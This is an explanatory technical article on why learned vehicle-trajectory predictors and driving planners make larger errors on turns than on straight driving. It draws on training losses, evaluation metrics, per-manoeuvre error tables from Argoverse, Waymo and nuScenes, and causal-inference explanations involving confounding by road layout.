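# Why learned vehicle-trajectory predictors do worse on turns: confounding, spurious correlation and skewed training data

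## How vehicle-trajectory predictors work and how they are scored

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the task of estimating where vehicles and other road users will be over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars depend on it because a car about to cross a junction has to choose its path before the surrounding traffic has finished moving. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes modular designs in which perception software first locates nearby road users, a predictor forecasts their motion, and a planner then picks a safe and comfortable path for the self-driving car. Most predictors today are neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic.

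These networks are accurate on average but much less accurate on turns and other uncommon manoeuvres. Some researchers attribute this to road layout and traffic acting as confounders, in the causal-inference sense. Others blame training data with too few turns, or networks that mostly extend a vehicle's past motion and make little use of the road ahead.

### One forecast, step by step

A car is approaching a crossroads, and its driver is about to turn left. A trajectory predictor takes as input the car's history, X, which is its observed positions over the last one to a few seconds. For example, two seconds at ten positions per second gives twenty points. The predictor also takes in the scene context, which consists of a lane map, S, and the recent tracks of the surrounding traffic, T.

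MultiPath++ (Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues, 2021), a predictor from the self-driving company Waymo, handles these inputs in a typical way. It first shifts and rotates all coordinates so that the target car sits at the origin with a fixed heading. It turns lane lines, crosswalks and stop lines into chains of short straight segments and gives the network the 128 nearest to the car. It encodes the neighbours' tracks as distances, orientations and speeds relative to the target car. Many earlier systems instead drew the whole scene as a top-down image and applied image-recognition networks to it.

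The predictor then works in three stages, which Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, found in every predictor they examined. An encoder turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. An interaction stage combines the vectors, so that a lane's representation depends on how the car is moving, and the car's representation depends on which lanes lie ahead. MultiPath++ does this by multiplying each element's vector, entry by entry, with a vector that summarises the rest of the scene. Other designs use attention, in which every element draws on every other with learned weights. Finally, a decoder produces K possible future paths, called hypotheses, where K is often six. Each hypothesis consists of a position for every future time step, an uncertainty around that position, and one probability for the whole path.

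For the car at the crossroads, the predictor might output two paths straight on at different speeds, three left turns of varying sharpness and a right turn. Training, not the architecture, determines how much that output depends on the history, the map and the traffic.

### How training corrects the paths

A predictor needs to output several paths because a single one can end up as an average of different manoeuvres. Suppose half the cars in the same position turn left and half go straight. A network that outputs one path and minimises the squared error will do best with a path between the two, across the corner, where nobody drives.

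One remedy is to treat the K hypotheses as a probability distribution and to train the network to make the recorded path as likely as possible. If y is the recorded path, H the number of future time steps, pₖ the probability of hypothesis k, and 𝒩ₖ,ₜ the bell-shaped (Gaussian) density around its position at step t, the likelihood loss is

$$L_{\text{likelihood}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \prod_{t=1}^{H} \mathcal{N}_{k,t}(y_t)$$

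This loss scores how well each hypothesis accounts for every recorded position, multiplies those scores together, weights the product by the hypothesis's probability, adds the weighted products over all K hypotheses, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. Because of the sum, every recorded path can pull every hypothesis towards it. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that training directly on this loss often ends in mode collapse, where all K hypotheses become nearly the same path.

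Most predictors therefore use best-of-K training, which the literature calls "winner-take-all". The training software finds the hypothesis k* nearest to the recorded path and corrects only that one:

$$L_{\text{best-of-}K} = -\log p_{k^*} - \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \mathcal{N}_{k^*,t}(y_t), \qquad k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert \hat{y}_k - y \rVert$$

Here ŷₖ is the k-th predicted path. The first term raises the probability of the winning path, which lowers the others because the probabilities sum to one. The second moves the winning path closer to the recording and leaves the losing paths where they are. A left turn in the data therefore improves the path that was already closest to it, without changing the shape of the straight-on path. *Recall to Predict* (2026) adopts the rule to avoid averaging over different manoeuvres.

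Best-of-K training makes a path's probability a poor guide to how likely the manoeuvre is. Wu and colleagues show that, at the optimum, each hypothesis sits at the mean of the recorded paths for which it was nearest. This is the solution of K-means, a classic method for sorting data into clusters, which tends to cut one dense cluster into several pieces. In a toy problem with three true clusters, best-of-K training spread its hypotheses widely but split the clusters, and the three most probable hypotheses missed one cluster altogether. Real predictors commonly start from 64 paths and merge or discard most of them to reach the final five or six, so a common manoeuvre can occupy many slots.

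### Scores and test data

The usual scores measure distance in metres between prediction and recording, again for the best of the K hypotheses:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert \hat{y}_{k,t} - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert \hat{y}_{k,H} - y_H \rVert$$

ADE stands for average displacement error and FDE for final displacement error. Suppose the car at the crossroads turns left over three seconds, with one position per second, and the predictor outputs two hypotheses. The table gives each position as metres ahead of the starting point and metres to its left.

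| Time | Recorded position | Path A (straight) | Error of A | Path B (left turn) | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 ahead, 0 left | 5, 0 | 0 m | 5, 0 | 0 m |
| 2 s | 9 ahead, 0 left | 10, 0 | 1 m | 9, 0.5 | 0.5 m |
| 3 s | 12 ahead, 4 left | 15, 0 | 5 m | 12, 3 | 1 m |

Path A has an average error of 2.0 m and path B 0.5 m, so minADE is 0.5 m. Their final errors are 5 m and 1 m, so minFDE is 1 m. A third score, the miss rate, is the share of cases in which no hypothesis ends within a set distance of the true endpoint. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) sets that distance at 2.0 m, so this forecast counts as a hit.

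The forecast would still be a hit if the predictor had given the straight path a probability of 0.9, because all three scores ignore the probabilities once the K paths are fixed. Scored on its most probable path alone (K = 1), the same forecast would have errors of 2.0 m and 5.0 m and count as a miss. Wilson and colleagues report a similar gap for the winner of a 2022 forecasting competition, which had a minFDE of 1.36 m over six paths and 4.61 m over one. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, found that minADE keeps improving as a model outputs more paths, whether or not the probabilities it gives them are accurate. They proposed also reporting mean average precision, which takes the probabilities into account and averages over eight path shapes, including left turns, right turns and U-turns, so that a rare shape counts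 as much as driving straight.

In a plain average, by contrast, the most common kind of driving dominates. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) compared MotionCNN, a neural predictor that placed third in Waymo's forecasting challenge, with a rule that keeps every vehicle at its current velocity. On the vehicles that the challenge had selected for interesting behaviour, MotionCNN had a minADE of 1.48 m and the rule 3.89 m. On the remaining vehicles the rule had the lower error, 0.64 m against 0.81 m, even though MotionCNN made six predictions for each vehicle and the rule made only one. MotionCNN had been trained only on the selected kind of vehicle. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on which vehicles the average includes.

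Most of the evidence comes from three public collections of driving recordings: Argoverse, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Argoverse, from the self-driving company Argo AI, has a successor with longer recordings.

| Dataset | History | Forecast | Positions per second | Size | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 2 s | 3 s | 10 | 324,000 scenarios | Pittsburgh, Miami |
| nuScenes | up to 2 s | 6 s | 2 | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | Boston, Singapore |
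| Waymo Open Motion | 1 s | 8 s | 10 | 104,000 segments of 20 s | six US cities |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 10 | 250,000 scenarios | six US cities |

Each nuScenes scene yields many forecasting cases; *Aware of the History* (2022) lists 32,186 for training, 8,560 for validation and 9,041 for testing. But nuScenes is a small dataset, with 5.5 hours of driving compared with Waymo's 574. Recent work still uses it. For example, *Foresight in Motion* (2025) trains and tests on nuScenes and both versions of Argoverse.

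Errors from different datasets are not directly comparable, because forecasts tend to be less accurate further ahead and the datasets score them over different horizons. Jost and colleagues point out that the usual nuScenes score applies at six seconds, while Waymo's averages over several horizons, such as three, five and eight seconds. The recordings are also not a representative sample of driving. Most driving is straight and steady, so the teams that built Waymo's dataset and both Argoverse versions searched their logs for lane changes, turns and close interactions.

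### Forecasting other cars and planning one's own path

Some of the evidence on turns comes from models that forecast other vehicles, and some from models that plan the self-driving car's own path. Bouzidi and colleagues formally define forecasting as estimating a probability distribution over another vehicle's future, given the scene. They define planning as finding the path that minimizes a cost function, which may penalize lost progress or discomfort, for example, subject to the physics of the car, the traffic rules and the need to avoid collisions.

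Learned planners resemble forecasters, because many of them train on recordings of human driving and learn to output the path that the human took. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes one that trains with the same best-of-K rule as the forecasters. It still differs from a forecaster in its input, which includes the car's own speed and acceleration and a driving command. Planners began to receive commands because, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains, the same view of a junction can call for going straight, turning left or turning right, depending on where the car is headed. When a forecaster misses another driver's turn, part of the error may be unavoidable, since nobody outside that car knew its route. A planner that had the command "turn left" and still planned the turn badly must have failed for some other reason.

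Researchers also score the two kinds of model differently. In open-loop evaluation, they compare a predicted path with a recording, which the prediction cannot affect. minADE, minFDE and miss rate are all open-loop scores. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives in a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next, and the score reflects measures such as collisions, progress along the route and departures from the road. Guan and colleagues give reasons why the results differ. An open-loop test places the model only in situations that a human driver got into, whereas in a closed-loop test it must deal with the results of its own mistakes. A safe path also scores worse in an open-loop test if the human chose a different one.

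Researchers disagree about how well open-loop accuracy predicts driving performance. Bouzidi and colleagues connected several forecasters to planners and ran them through fifty interactive scenes in a simulator. A forecaster called MTR had a minADE of 0.60 m on recordings like those it had trained on, and a version with 86 per cent fewer parameters had 0.64 m. With a planner that prepares for several possible futures, the small version collided in one scene and the large one in four. These are too few collisions to call the small model safer, but the large model's extra accuracy brought no visible benefit. However, a crude forecaster that ignored the scene, with errors several times as large, scored worst with that planner. For models that plan the car's own path, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier findings that ADE and FDE have no reliable correlation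 with closed-loop driving scores. Newer open-loop scores, which check a planned path for collisions, for leaving the road and for progress, ranked eight planners in almost the same order as the simulator did.

By contrast, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that closed-loop failures fell steadily, along with open-loop errors, as Waymo used more computing power to train one family of models. Both sets of results can be right if distance errors are good for measuring whether a single design is improving but bad for comparing different designs. For turns, a smaller error on recordings is therefore evidence of better forecasting, but only weak evidence of safer driving.

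### Confounders, backdoor paths and spurious correlations

The claim that road layout misleads predictors uses terms from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from associations. A spurious correlation is a pattern that improves predictions on the training data but fails when conditions change, because it does not reflect what causes the behaviour. *Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. If the training recordings contain many left turns at crossroads, a network may attribute the turns to the crossroads and give too little weight to the person's own motion. At a new crossroads, it then forecasts a left turn for someone who is already slowing and drifting to the right. This example is only an illustration, and the paper's experiments were on pedestrians rather than cars.

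A confounder is a variable that influences both an input and the outcome, and so creates an association between them that is not causal. Road layout, S, is a confounder in trajectory prediction. A crossroads influences a vehicle's history X, because drivers brake and change lanes as they approach it, and its future path Y, because it determines which turns are possible. Drawn with arrows for influence, this is X ← S → Y. Causal theorists call a route from X to Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X a backdoor path. Because of this path, braking and turning go together in the recordings even where braking does not cause a turn. For example, braking for a dog on a straight road does not lead to a turn.

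To isolate the effect of the history, a researcher has to block the backdoor path. One way is backdoor adjustment, which means comparing only cars on the same kind of road and then averaging over the kinds of road. *Towards Robust Trajectory Representations* (2024) takes this method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and *CILF* (2023) builds on the same idea to forecast vehicle trajectories in unfamiliar conditions. *Beyond Patterns* (2025) uses the term "confounder" more loosely. It counts both the map S and the traffic T as confounders because they influence multiple other variables, without requiring that the history and the future path be among them.

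Confounders and spurious correlations are easy to confuse, and the crossroads example contains both. The road layout is a confounder, but a good forecast should still use it because it does affect the future path. For example, a car can't turn left where there is no road to the left. The network also learned to favor left turns from the mix of turns in its training data, and this spurious correlation does not hold in a new town.

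## How rare turns are in the data and how much larger the errors on them are

Public driving datasets contain far more straight driving than turning. Khandelwal, Qi and colleagues (2020) report in *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that the target vehicle drives straight for the whole five seconds in more than 80 per cent of Argoverse scenarios. They describe nuScenes as richer in turns and junctions, but Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, classed only about a tenth of its validation samples as turns by the self-driving car.

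*Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (Gadzhiev and Morochko, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count of turns. It sorts all 24,984 scenarios in the Argoverse 2 test set by the angle between the target's heading at the moment of the forecast and its direction of travel six seconds later.

| Motion over the next six seconds | Scenarios | Share |
|---|---|---|
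| Straight (under 15°) | 18,518 | 74% |
| In between (15° to 45°) | 2,415 | 10% |
| Turn (over 45°) | 3,213 | 13% |
| Stationary (path under 1 m) | 462 | 2% |
| No clear direction | 376 | 2% |

About 92 per cent of the targets are vehicles, and the rest are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. "Straight" refers only to direction, so it includes cars that brake for a junction or pull away from a stop. The researchers chose the 15° and 45° limits themselves. The labels seem reliable, since a check of 100 turns found three mistakes. The Argoverse teams searched their logs for turns, so turns are probably even rarer in ordinary driving.

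*PrognoseNet* (Kurbiel, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2020) plots where the self-driving car in Argoverse ends up two and four seconds later, relative to where it started. Positions off the straight line were several orders of magnitude less probable than positions on it. This gap overstates how rare turns are, because straight paths overlap in a narrow strip while turning paths spread over a wide area, so each spot in that area gets very few visits. But a network that learns to output positions is trained on data in roughly this form, with very few examples of any particular place to the side of the car.

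Waymo's dataset is more varied, partly because Ettinger and colleagues selected up to eight road users to forecast in each scene and favoured those that did not move straight or at constant velocity. Other researchers have copied this. The nuPlan recordings come with no such selection, so in *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning*, Steiner, Wagner and colleagues (2025) scored every road user on change of heading, sideways movement, acceleration and progress, and forecast those with the highest scores. The share of turns in a test set therefore depends partly on how its builders chose the road users.

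### Errors by manoeuvre on Argoverse and Waymo

To measure errors on turns, researchers first have to find the turns. Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *MEAT*, wrote software that does this from the lanes a vehicle used. MEAT stands for "Maneuver Extraction from Agent Trajectories", and it works in these steps:

1. At each time step, the software measures the distance d from the vehicle to the centre of every nearby lane segment and turns it into a confidence, p = max(0, 1 − d/5 m). It keeps segments with a confidence above 0.5, which means those whose centre line is less than 2.5 m away.
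2. It searches for chains of segments that lead from a lane the vehicle occupied at the start of the recording to one it occupied at the end. Each step in a chain must be one that the lane map allows, either to the next segment along or to a neighbouring lane.
3. If several chains fit, as can happen where lanes overlap inside a junction, it keeps the one with the highest average confidence.
4. It reads the manoeuvre from the chain. A chain with a left-turn segment is a left turn, one with both left-turn and right-turn segments gets the label "both", and one with neither is straight. A move to a neighbouring lane is a lane change.

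If a map does not mark which segments are turns, the software infers which ones are from how sharply they bend, how much the direction changes along them and how they connect to other segments. It can mistake a swerve around an obstacle for a lane change. The labels also cover the whole recording, including the history before the forecast, so some vehicles labeled as turning had already begun to turn by then.

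Schmidt and colleagues ran the software on Argoverse and Waymo. Almost all the vehicles in Argoverse went straight and kept to their lane, while Waymo had more turns and lane changes. They then tested three forecasters on Argoverse's 39,000 validation scenarios. LaneGCN and DenseTNT use the lane map, and CRAT-Pred uses only the tracks of the target and its neighbours. They also adapted LaneGCN to Waymo. Each model predicted six possible trajectories per target. The table gives the average minFDE in metres ± standard deviation.

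| Model and dataset | Straight | Left turn | Right turn | Lane change left | Lane change right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN, Argoverse | 0.92 ± 1.18 | 1.42 ± 1.38 | 1.60 ± 1.58 | 1.83 ± 2.09 | 1.50 ± 1.34 |
| DenseTNT, Argoverse | 0.93 ± 1.61 | 1.35 ± 1.69 | 1.51 ± 1.85 | 1.82 ± 2.34 | 1.50 ± 2.07 |
| CRAT-Pred, Argoverse | 1.21 ± 1.55 | 2.09 ± 2.46 | 2.51 ± 2.86 | 2.17 ± 2.45 | 2.09 ± 2.52 |
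| LaneGCN, Waymo | 0.71 ± 1.20 | 0.93 ± 1.21 | 0.89 ± 1.11 | 1.01 ± 1.34 | 0.95 ± 1.14 |

On Argoverse, the two models that use a map had errors 45 to 74 per cent higher on turns than on straight paths. CRAT-Pred, which doesn't use one, had errors 73 per cent higher on left turns and about double on right turns. Lane changes were as difficult as turns. Errors were larger on right turns than on left turns for all three models, which Schmidt and colleagues attribute to fewer right turns in the training data.

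Grouping the same forecasts by the tightest bend in the vehicle's lanes, instead of by turn label, shows a similar pattern. LaneGCN's minFDE on Argoverse was 0.88 m where that bend had a radius of more than 20 m, and between 1.45 m and 1.91 m where it was tighter.

Most of the standard deviations, which show how much the error varies between vehicles, are larger than the averages. Because errors can't be negative, this means that most are small and a minority are very large. It also means that the categories overlap heavily, and LaneGCN forecast many turns better than many straight paths. So the manoeuvre alone is a poor guide to how accurate a single forecast will be.

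The difference between the averages is still real, because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. LaneGCN's error was 0.50 m higher on left turns than on straight paths, with a standard deviation of 1.38 m on left turns. About seventy left turns would be enough to put that gap at three standard errors, and a validation set of 39,000 scenarios very likely has many more. The gap of 0.18 m between left and right turns is less certain, since it would need roughly 550 turns of each kind to reach two standard errors. All three models show this gap, but they were tested on the same vehicles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. The standard deviations also don't measure how much the results would change if the researchers trained the models again.

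On Waymo the gap between turns and straight paths was only about 0.2 m, and measured by minADE it almost disappeared (0.52 m straight, 0.55 m left, 0.53 m right). This fits the idea that more turns in the training data help, but it is only one model, and its errors on Waymo are oddly low. Schmidt and colleagues give a forecast horizon of eight seconds for Waymo and three for Argoverse, yet the errors on Waymo are lower. Errors normally grow quickly with the horizon. For the baseline model that Steiner and colleagues tested, minFDE rose from 0.54 m at three seconds to 1.75 m at eight. Waymo has more slow vehicles, which are easier to forecast, but this can't fully explain the low errors, because LaneGCN had a minFDE of only 1.02 m even on Waymo vehicles averaging 16 to 20 metres per second. The comparison between manoeuvres on Waymo is probably more trustworthy than the comparison between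 Waymo and Argoverse.

### Newer models

The forecaster that Gadzhiev and Morochko trained in 2026 has much larger errors than LaneGCN, DenseTNT and CRAT-Pred (2020 to 2022) because it is a small network that uses only the target's history and makes a single prediction. When it received one past position per second, its average error along the path was 3.75 m over all scenarios. Their figures imply an error of about 6.7 m on turns, so turns, which made up 13 per cent of the scenarios, accounted for about 23 per cent of the total error. A rule that keeps the target at its current velocity also did worse on turns, with an error of 8.50 m against 5.09 m overall.

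More of the recent evidence comes from planners, which generally know the route from a driving command. Researchers have tested them on two sets of turns from the nuScenes validation data. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses 689 samples, taken from earlier work, in which the car has to turn. Song and colleagues built Turning-nuScenes, which has 680 samples from 17 of the 150 validation scenes. They selected turns by how much the recorded path changes between half a second and three seconds ahead. *PrismAD* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests newer planners on Turning-nuScenes.

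The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned and the recorded path over three seconds, and the percentage of planned paths that would hit another road user.

| Planner | Error, all | Error, turns | Increase | Collisions, all | Collisions, turns | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.95 | 1.59 | 67% | 0.45% | 0.47% | Yasarla and colleagues |
| VAD-T | 0.91 | 1.27 | 40% | 0.39% | 0.39% | Yasarla and colleagues |
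| PARA-Drive | 0.66 | 1.08 | 64% | 0.26% | 0.24% | Yasarla and colleagues |
| AD-MLP | 0.66 | 1.13 | 71% | 0.28% | 1.40% | Yasarla and colleagues |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.86 | 41% | 0.08% | 0.40% | Song and colleagues |
| MomAD | 0.60 | 0.76 | 27% | 0.09% | 0.32% | Song and colleagues |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.62 | 9% | 0.08% | 0.06% | Ding and colleagues |
| PrismAD | 0.55 | 0.59 | 7% | 0.04% | 0.01% | Ding and colleagues |

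All eight planners did worse on turns, by 7 to 71 per cent. The newest planners had the smallest gaps. Ding and colleagues built PrismAD on DiffusionDrive, which already had most of the improvement on turns. Their version built on SparseDrive had an error of 0.71 m on turns, compared with 0.86 m for SparseDrive.

The size of each gap also depends on the model's inputs and the forecast horizon. Yasarla and colleagues tested a version of SparseDrive that receives the car's own speed and acceleration, and its error was 31 per cent higher on turns, rather than 41 per cent. When Song and colleagues extended the forecast to six seconds, SparseDrive's error at the end of the path was 2.95 m on all samples and 3.36 m on turns, a gap of 14 per cent. MomAD's was 2.45 m on all samples and 2.51 m on turns.

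Turning-nuScenes is too small to settle fine differences. Its 680 samples amount to something like 17 independent cases, because samples from one scene are half a second apart and largely show the same turn. A nuScenes scene has about 40 annotated moments, so 680 samples would make 17 whole scenes, which suggests that the subset may include the straight driving before and after each turn. If so, the true gap on turns is larger than the table shows. The collision rates are even less certain. A rate of 0.06 per cent corresponds to less than one sample out of 680, so PrismAD's rate of 0.01 per cent, compared with DiffusionDrive's 0.06, is not evidence that PrismAD turns more safely.

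### How an average hides the gap

If p is the share of turns in a test set, the average error is

$$E_{\text{all}} = p\,E_{\text{turn}} + (1-p)\,E_{\text{other}}$$

When a tenth of the samples are turns, a planner whose error falls by 1 cm on everything else can get 9 cm worse on turns and keep the same average. The average can also hide an improvement on turns. SparseDrive and MomAD have almost the same average error on the whole validation set, 0.61 m and 0.60 m. Without the turns, both have an error of about 0.58 m, so MomAD's advantage comes from turns, where its error is 0.10 m lower.

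PARA-Drive and AD-MLP, a planner that needs no camera, have the same average error over all samples, 0.66 m, and nearly the same collision rate. On turns, AD-MLP's error is only slightly higher than PARA-Drive's, but its planned paths collide with something almost six times as often.

The gap is larger for rarer cases. Khandelwal and colleagues picked out about 350 "blind turns" from the Argoverse validation set, in which the vehicle drove straight during the two seconds of history and then turned or changed lane. Their forecaster, WIMP, had a minFDE of 1.14 m on the whole validation set and 3.52 m on the blind turns, and its miss rate rose from 12 to 49 per cent. These cases were chosen to be hard, since the history gives little hint of what comes next, so the gap is larger than for turns in general. They make up less than 1 per cent of the validation set, so forecasting every one of them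 perfectly would have improved WIMP's average minFDE by only about 3 cm.

The ranking of models can also change on turns. On the Argoverse test set, SAMMP, a joint winner of the 2019 Argoverse forecasting challenge, had a minFDE of 1.55 m, close to WIMP's 1.42 m, but on blind turns the gap widened to 4.91 m against 3.52 m. A simple baseline that forces its forecasts to follow the lanes had a minFDE of 4.19 m on the test set, about three times WIMP's, but beat WIMP on blind turns with 2.64 m. It was better only at the endpoint, because its error on blind turns averaged over the whole path was 3.01 m against WIMP's 1.62 m.

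### Waymo's score by path shape

Waymo's mean average precision (mAP), which gives eight path shapes equal weight, is an attempt to fix this problem. The rules of Waymo's *motion prediction* challenge set aside one group for road users that stay put, three for roughly straight paths (dead ahead, veering left or veering right), two for turns and two for U-turns. Within each group, the scoring software ranks all forecasts from most to least confident and counts a forecast as correct if it is not a miss. It then works down the list and tracks precision, which is the share of forecasts so far that were correct, and recall, which is the share of recorded paths that some forecast has matched. Average precision (AP) combines the two into one number for the group, and mAP is the plain average over the groups:

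$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{b=1}^{8} \text{AP}_b$$

Four of the eight groups are turns or U-turns, so turning accounts for half of the score no matter how rare it is in the data. A model also loses points when it correctly predicts a left turn but gives it a low probability, because its confident wrong forecasts rank above the correct one.

mAP still has weaknesses as a measure of performance on turns. It is a single number, so two models with the same mAP can fail on different manoeuvres. Every group counts equally, so a few U-turns can move the score as much as thousands of straight paths. In Waymo's *interaction prediction* challenge, where models forecast two road users together, the group depends on the path of only one of them, and the choice of which one is arbitrary. A pair in which one car goes straight and the other turns left across its path can therefore count as straight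 driving. Waymo is not holding formal competitions in 2026, but according to Waymo's *Challenges* page its leaderboards remain open to new models.

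## The view that road layout and traffic act as confounders

One explanation for the larger errors on turns, proposed by Bonan Wang, Haicheng Liao and colleagues in *Beyond Patterns*, is that road layout and surrounding traffic act as confounders during training. In their account, the map, S, affects both the history X and the future path Y. A network therefore learns associations between past and future motion that depend on which roads were recorded, and its forecasts lean towards the most common situations. If most recorded paths are straight, they argue, the network may neglect details of the scene that matter for turns. They also count the surrounding traffic, T, as a confounder, which makes it harder for the network to learn how much the neighbours and the car's own history each affect what happens next.

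The example of straight paths combines two problems that can occur separately: a shortage of turns in the data and confounding by road layout. A shortage of turns would harm a network even if the layout had no influence on a vehicle's past trajectory. The layout would still confound past and future trajectories in a dataset with as many turns as straight paths. A method that removes confounding might therefore do little to improve predictions on turns if the shortage is the real problem.

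### The causal graph

The graph in *Beyond Patterns* has four variables and five arrows:

- S → X: the road layout influences how the car has been moving.
- S → Y: the layout influences where the car goes next.
- S → T: the layout influences how the neighbours move.
- X → Y: the car's past motion influences its future path.
- T → Y: the neighbours influence the car's future path.

The map S is a confounder in the strict sense. It creates the backdoor path X ← S → Y and a second one, T ← S → Y. At a crossroads, the neighbours slow down and the target often turns, so slow neighbours and turns are correlated in the recordings even if the target's driver ignores the neighbours.

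The traffic is not a confounder in that sense, because the graph has no arrow from T to X. It also doesn't meet the looser definition in *Beyond Patterns*, since its only outgoing arrow leads to Y. The only backdoor path through the traffic, X ← S → T → Y, also passes through the map, so adjusting for the map blocks it. If the graph were right, the traffic would need no separate correction.

The graph is probably incomplete, though. A slow lorry ahead makes a car brake during the two seconds of history and keeps it slow afterwards, so T should have arrows into both X and Y. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a comparable case, in which traffic density influences both the time to collision (how soon two vehicles would meet at their current speeds) and the manoeuvre the driver chooses.

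Traffic can also be a mediator, a variable that carries part of a cause's effect. For example, when a car drifts towards the next lane, a driver behind may make room, and the car then completes the lane change. The other driver's reaction is a step between the car's past movement and its future movement. In *Beyond Patterns*, T includes the neighbours' predicted movements as well as their past ones, so it probably mixes confounding with mediation. If so, adjusting for T can remove part of the real effect of the car's history along with the misleading association caused by confounding.

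*CaDeT* (Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, 2024) instead separates causal patterns in the surroundings from spurious ones, then intervenes on the spurious ones so that the network learns to ignore them. In the paper's example, one vehicle near the target makes it slow down and another has no effect on it. Because the two vehicles' movements are related, a network can learn to react to the irrelevant one.

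### Averaging over kinds of road

For a map that comes in n kinds, s₁ to sₙ, the formula for backdoor adjustment is

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(Y \mid X, S = s_i)\, P(s_i)$$

The notation do(X) means setting the history X instead of observing it. A forecast from the observed history alone would use the same sum with P(sᵢ | X) in place of P(sᵢ), so the two forecasts differ only in how much weight they give each kind of road.

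Suppose 20 per cent of recorded cars are at a crossroads and 80 per cent are on a straight road. At the crossroads, 75 per cent of drivers brake. Of those who brake, 60 per cent turn, compared with 20 per cent of those who do not. On the straight road, 5 per cent brake and nobody turns. Out of 1,000 cars, 190 brake and 90 of these turn, which is 47 per cent. Of the 810 that do not brake, 10 turn, or about 1 per cent. Braking therefore seems to raise the chance of a turn by 46 percentage points. Backdoor adjustment gives 0.2 × 60 = 12 per cent with braking and 0.2 × 20 = 4 per cent without it, a difference of 8 points. Most of the association came from the road layout, although a forecaster who can see that a braking car is at a crossroads may prefer the unadjusted figure of 60 per cent.

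The adjustment changes how much weight each kind of road gets but leaves the figures of 60 and 20 per cent unchanged, because they come straight from the recordings. If the recordings contain too few turns at crossroads for a network to learn what they look like, averaging over kinds of road does not add the missing examples.

Ge, Song and Huang (2023), in *Causal Intervention for Human Trajectory Prediction with Cross Attention Mechanism*, applied the formula to pedestrians, with the social environment as the confounder. People in crowded places often walk in groups, so a network may treat any two people walking side by side in a crowd as a group, though they may be moving in parallel only because the crowd forces them to. Because there is no list of social environments to average over, Ge and colleagues had the network learn 32 vectors, each meant to represent a typical environment. They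 gave each a probability of 1/32 because they did not know the true frequencies.

Equal weights are a strong assumption. In the crossroads example, weighting the two kinds of road equally would give 30 per cent with braking and 10 per cent without it, instead of the adjusted figures of 12 and 4. The network also follows the formula only loosely. Its attention layer gives more weight to the vectors that best match the pedestrian's own features, but under the adjustment the weights should not depend on the history.

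### Subtracting a forecast made without the history

Chen and colleagues had already tried another method on pedestrians. Their network makes one prediction from the history X and the environment E, and a second from the same environment with a stand-in x′ for the history. The final forecast is the difference:

$$\hat{Y}_{\text{causal}} = f(X, E) - f(x', E)$$

The stand-in can be a vector of zeros, the mean of all histories or a random vector. The second prediction captures what the network expects from the environment alone, such as a left turn at a particular crossroads. Subtracting it is meant to remove that expectation. Chen and colleagues train the network so that the difference matches the recorded path.

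If the network's output were the sum of a history term and an environment term, f(X, E) = a(X) + b(E), the difference would be a(X) − a(x′). The environment would drop out, including the bend in the road that a turning car is about to follow. A real network can avoid this by learning terms that depend on both inputs, and training on the difference encourages it to do so. The method still favours the history over the scene, as Chen and colleagues intended. This could be the wrong choice for vehicle turns, because predictors may already rely too much on past motion.

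Ge and colleagues object that the subtraction is a form of mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which causes act, and does not remove confounding. Setting the history to zero intervenes on the network's input, but the network's response still reflects the associations in its training data. They consider the two methods complementary and combined them in one of their experiments.

Both groups tested their methods on two public collections, ETH and UCY, which together contain five scenes. They trained on four scenes and tested on the fifth, so the test scene was always new to the network. Each network produced 20 paths per person, and the score is the error of the best one. The table gives the average and final errors in metres, averaged over the five scenes. "Re-run" is the result each group got when it trained the original network itself.

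| Network | Method added | Published | Re-run | With the method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGAT | Subtraction | 0.43 / 0.83 | 0.47 / 0.93 | 0.40 / 0.77 | Chen and colleagues |
| Social-STGCNN | Subtraction | 0.44 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.75 | 0.43 / 0.66 | Chen and colleagues |
| STGAT | Adjustment | 0.43 / 0.83 | 0.47 / 0.99 | 0.42 / 0.90 | Ge and colleagues |
| Social-STGCNN | Adjustment | 0.44 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.75 | 0.42 / 0.71 | Ge and colleagues |
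| TF | Adjustment | 0.54 / 1.17 | 0.56 / 1.20 | 0.52 / 1.12 | Ge and colleagues |
| STGAT with subtraction | Adjustment | 0.40 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.79 | Ge and colleagues |

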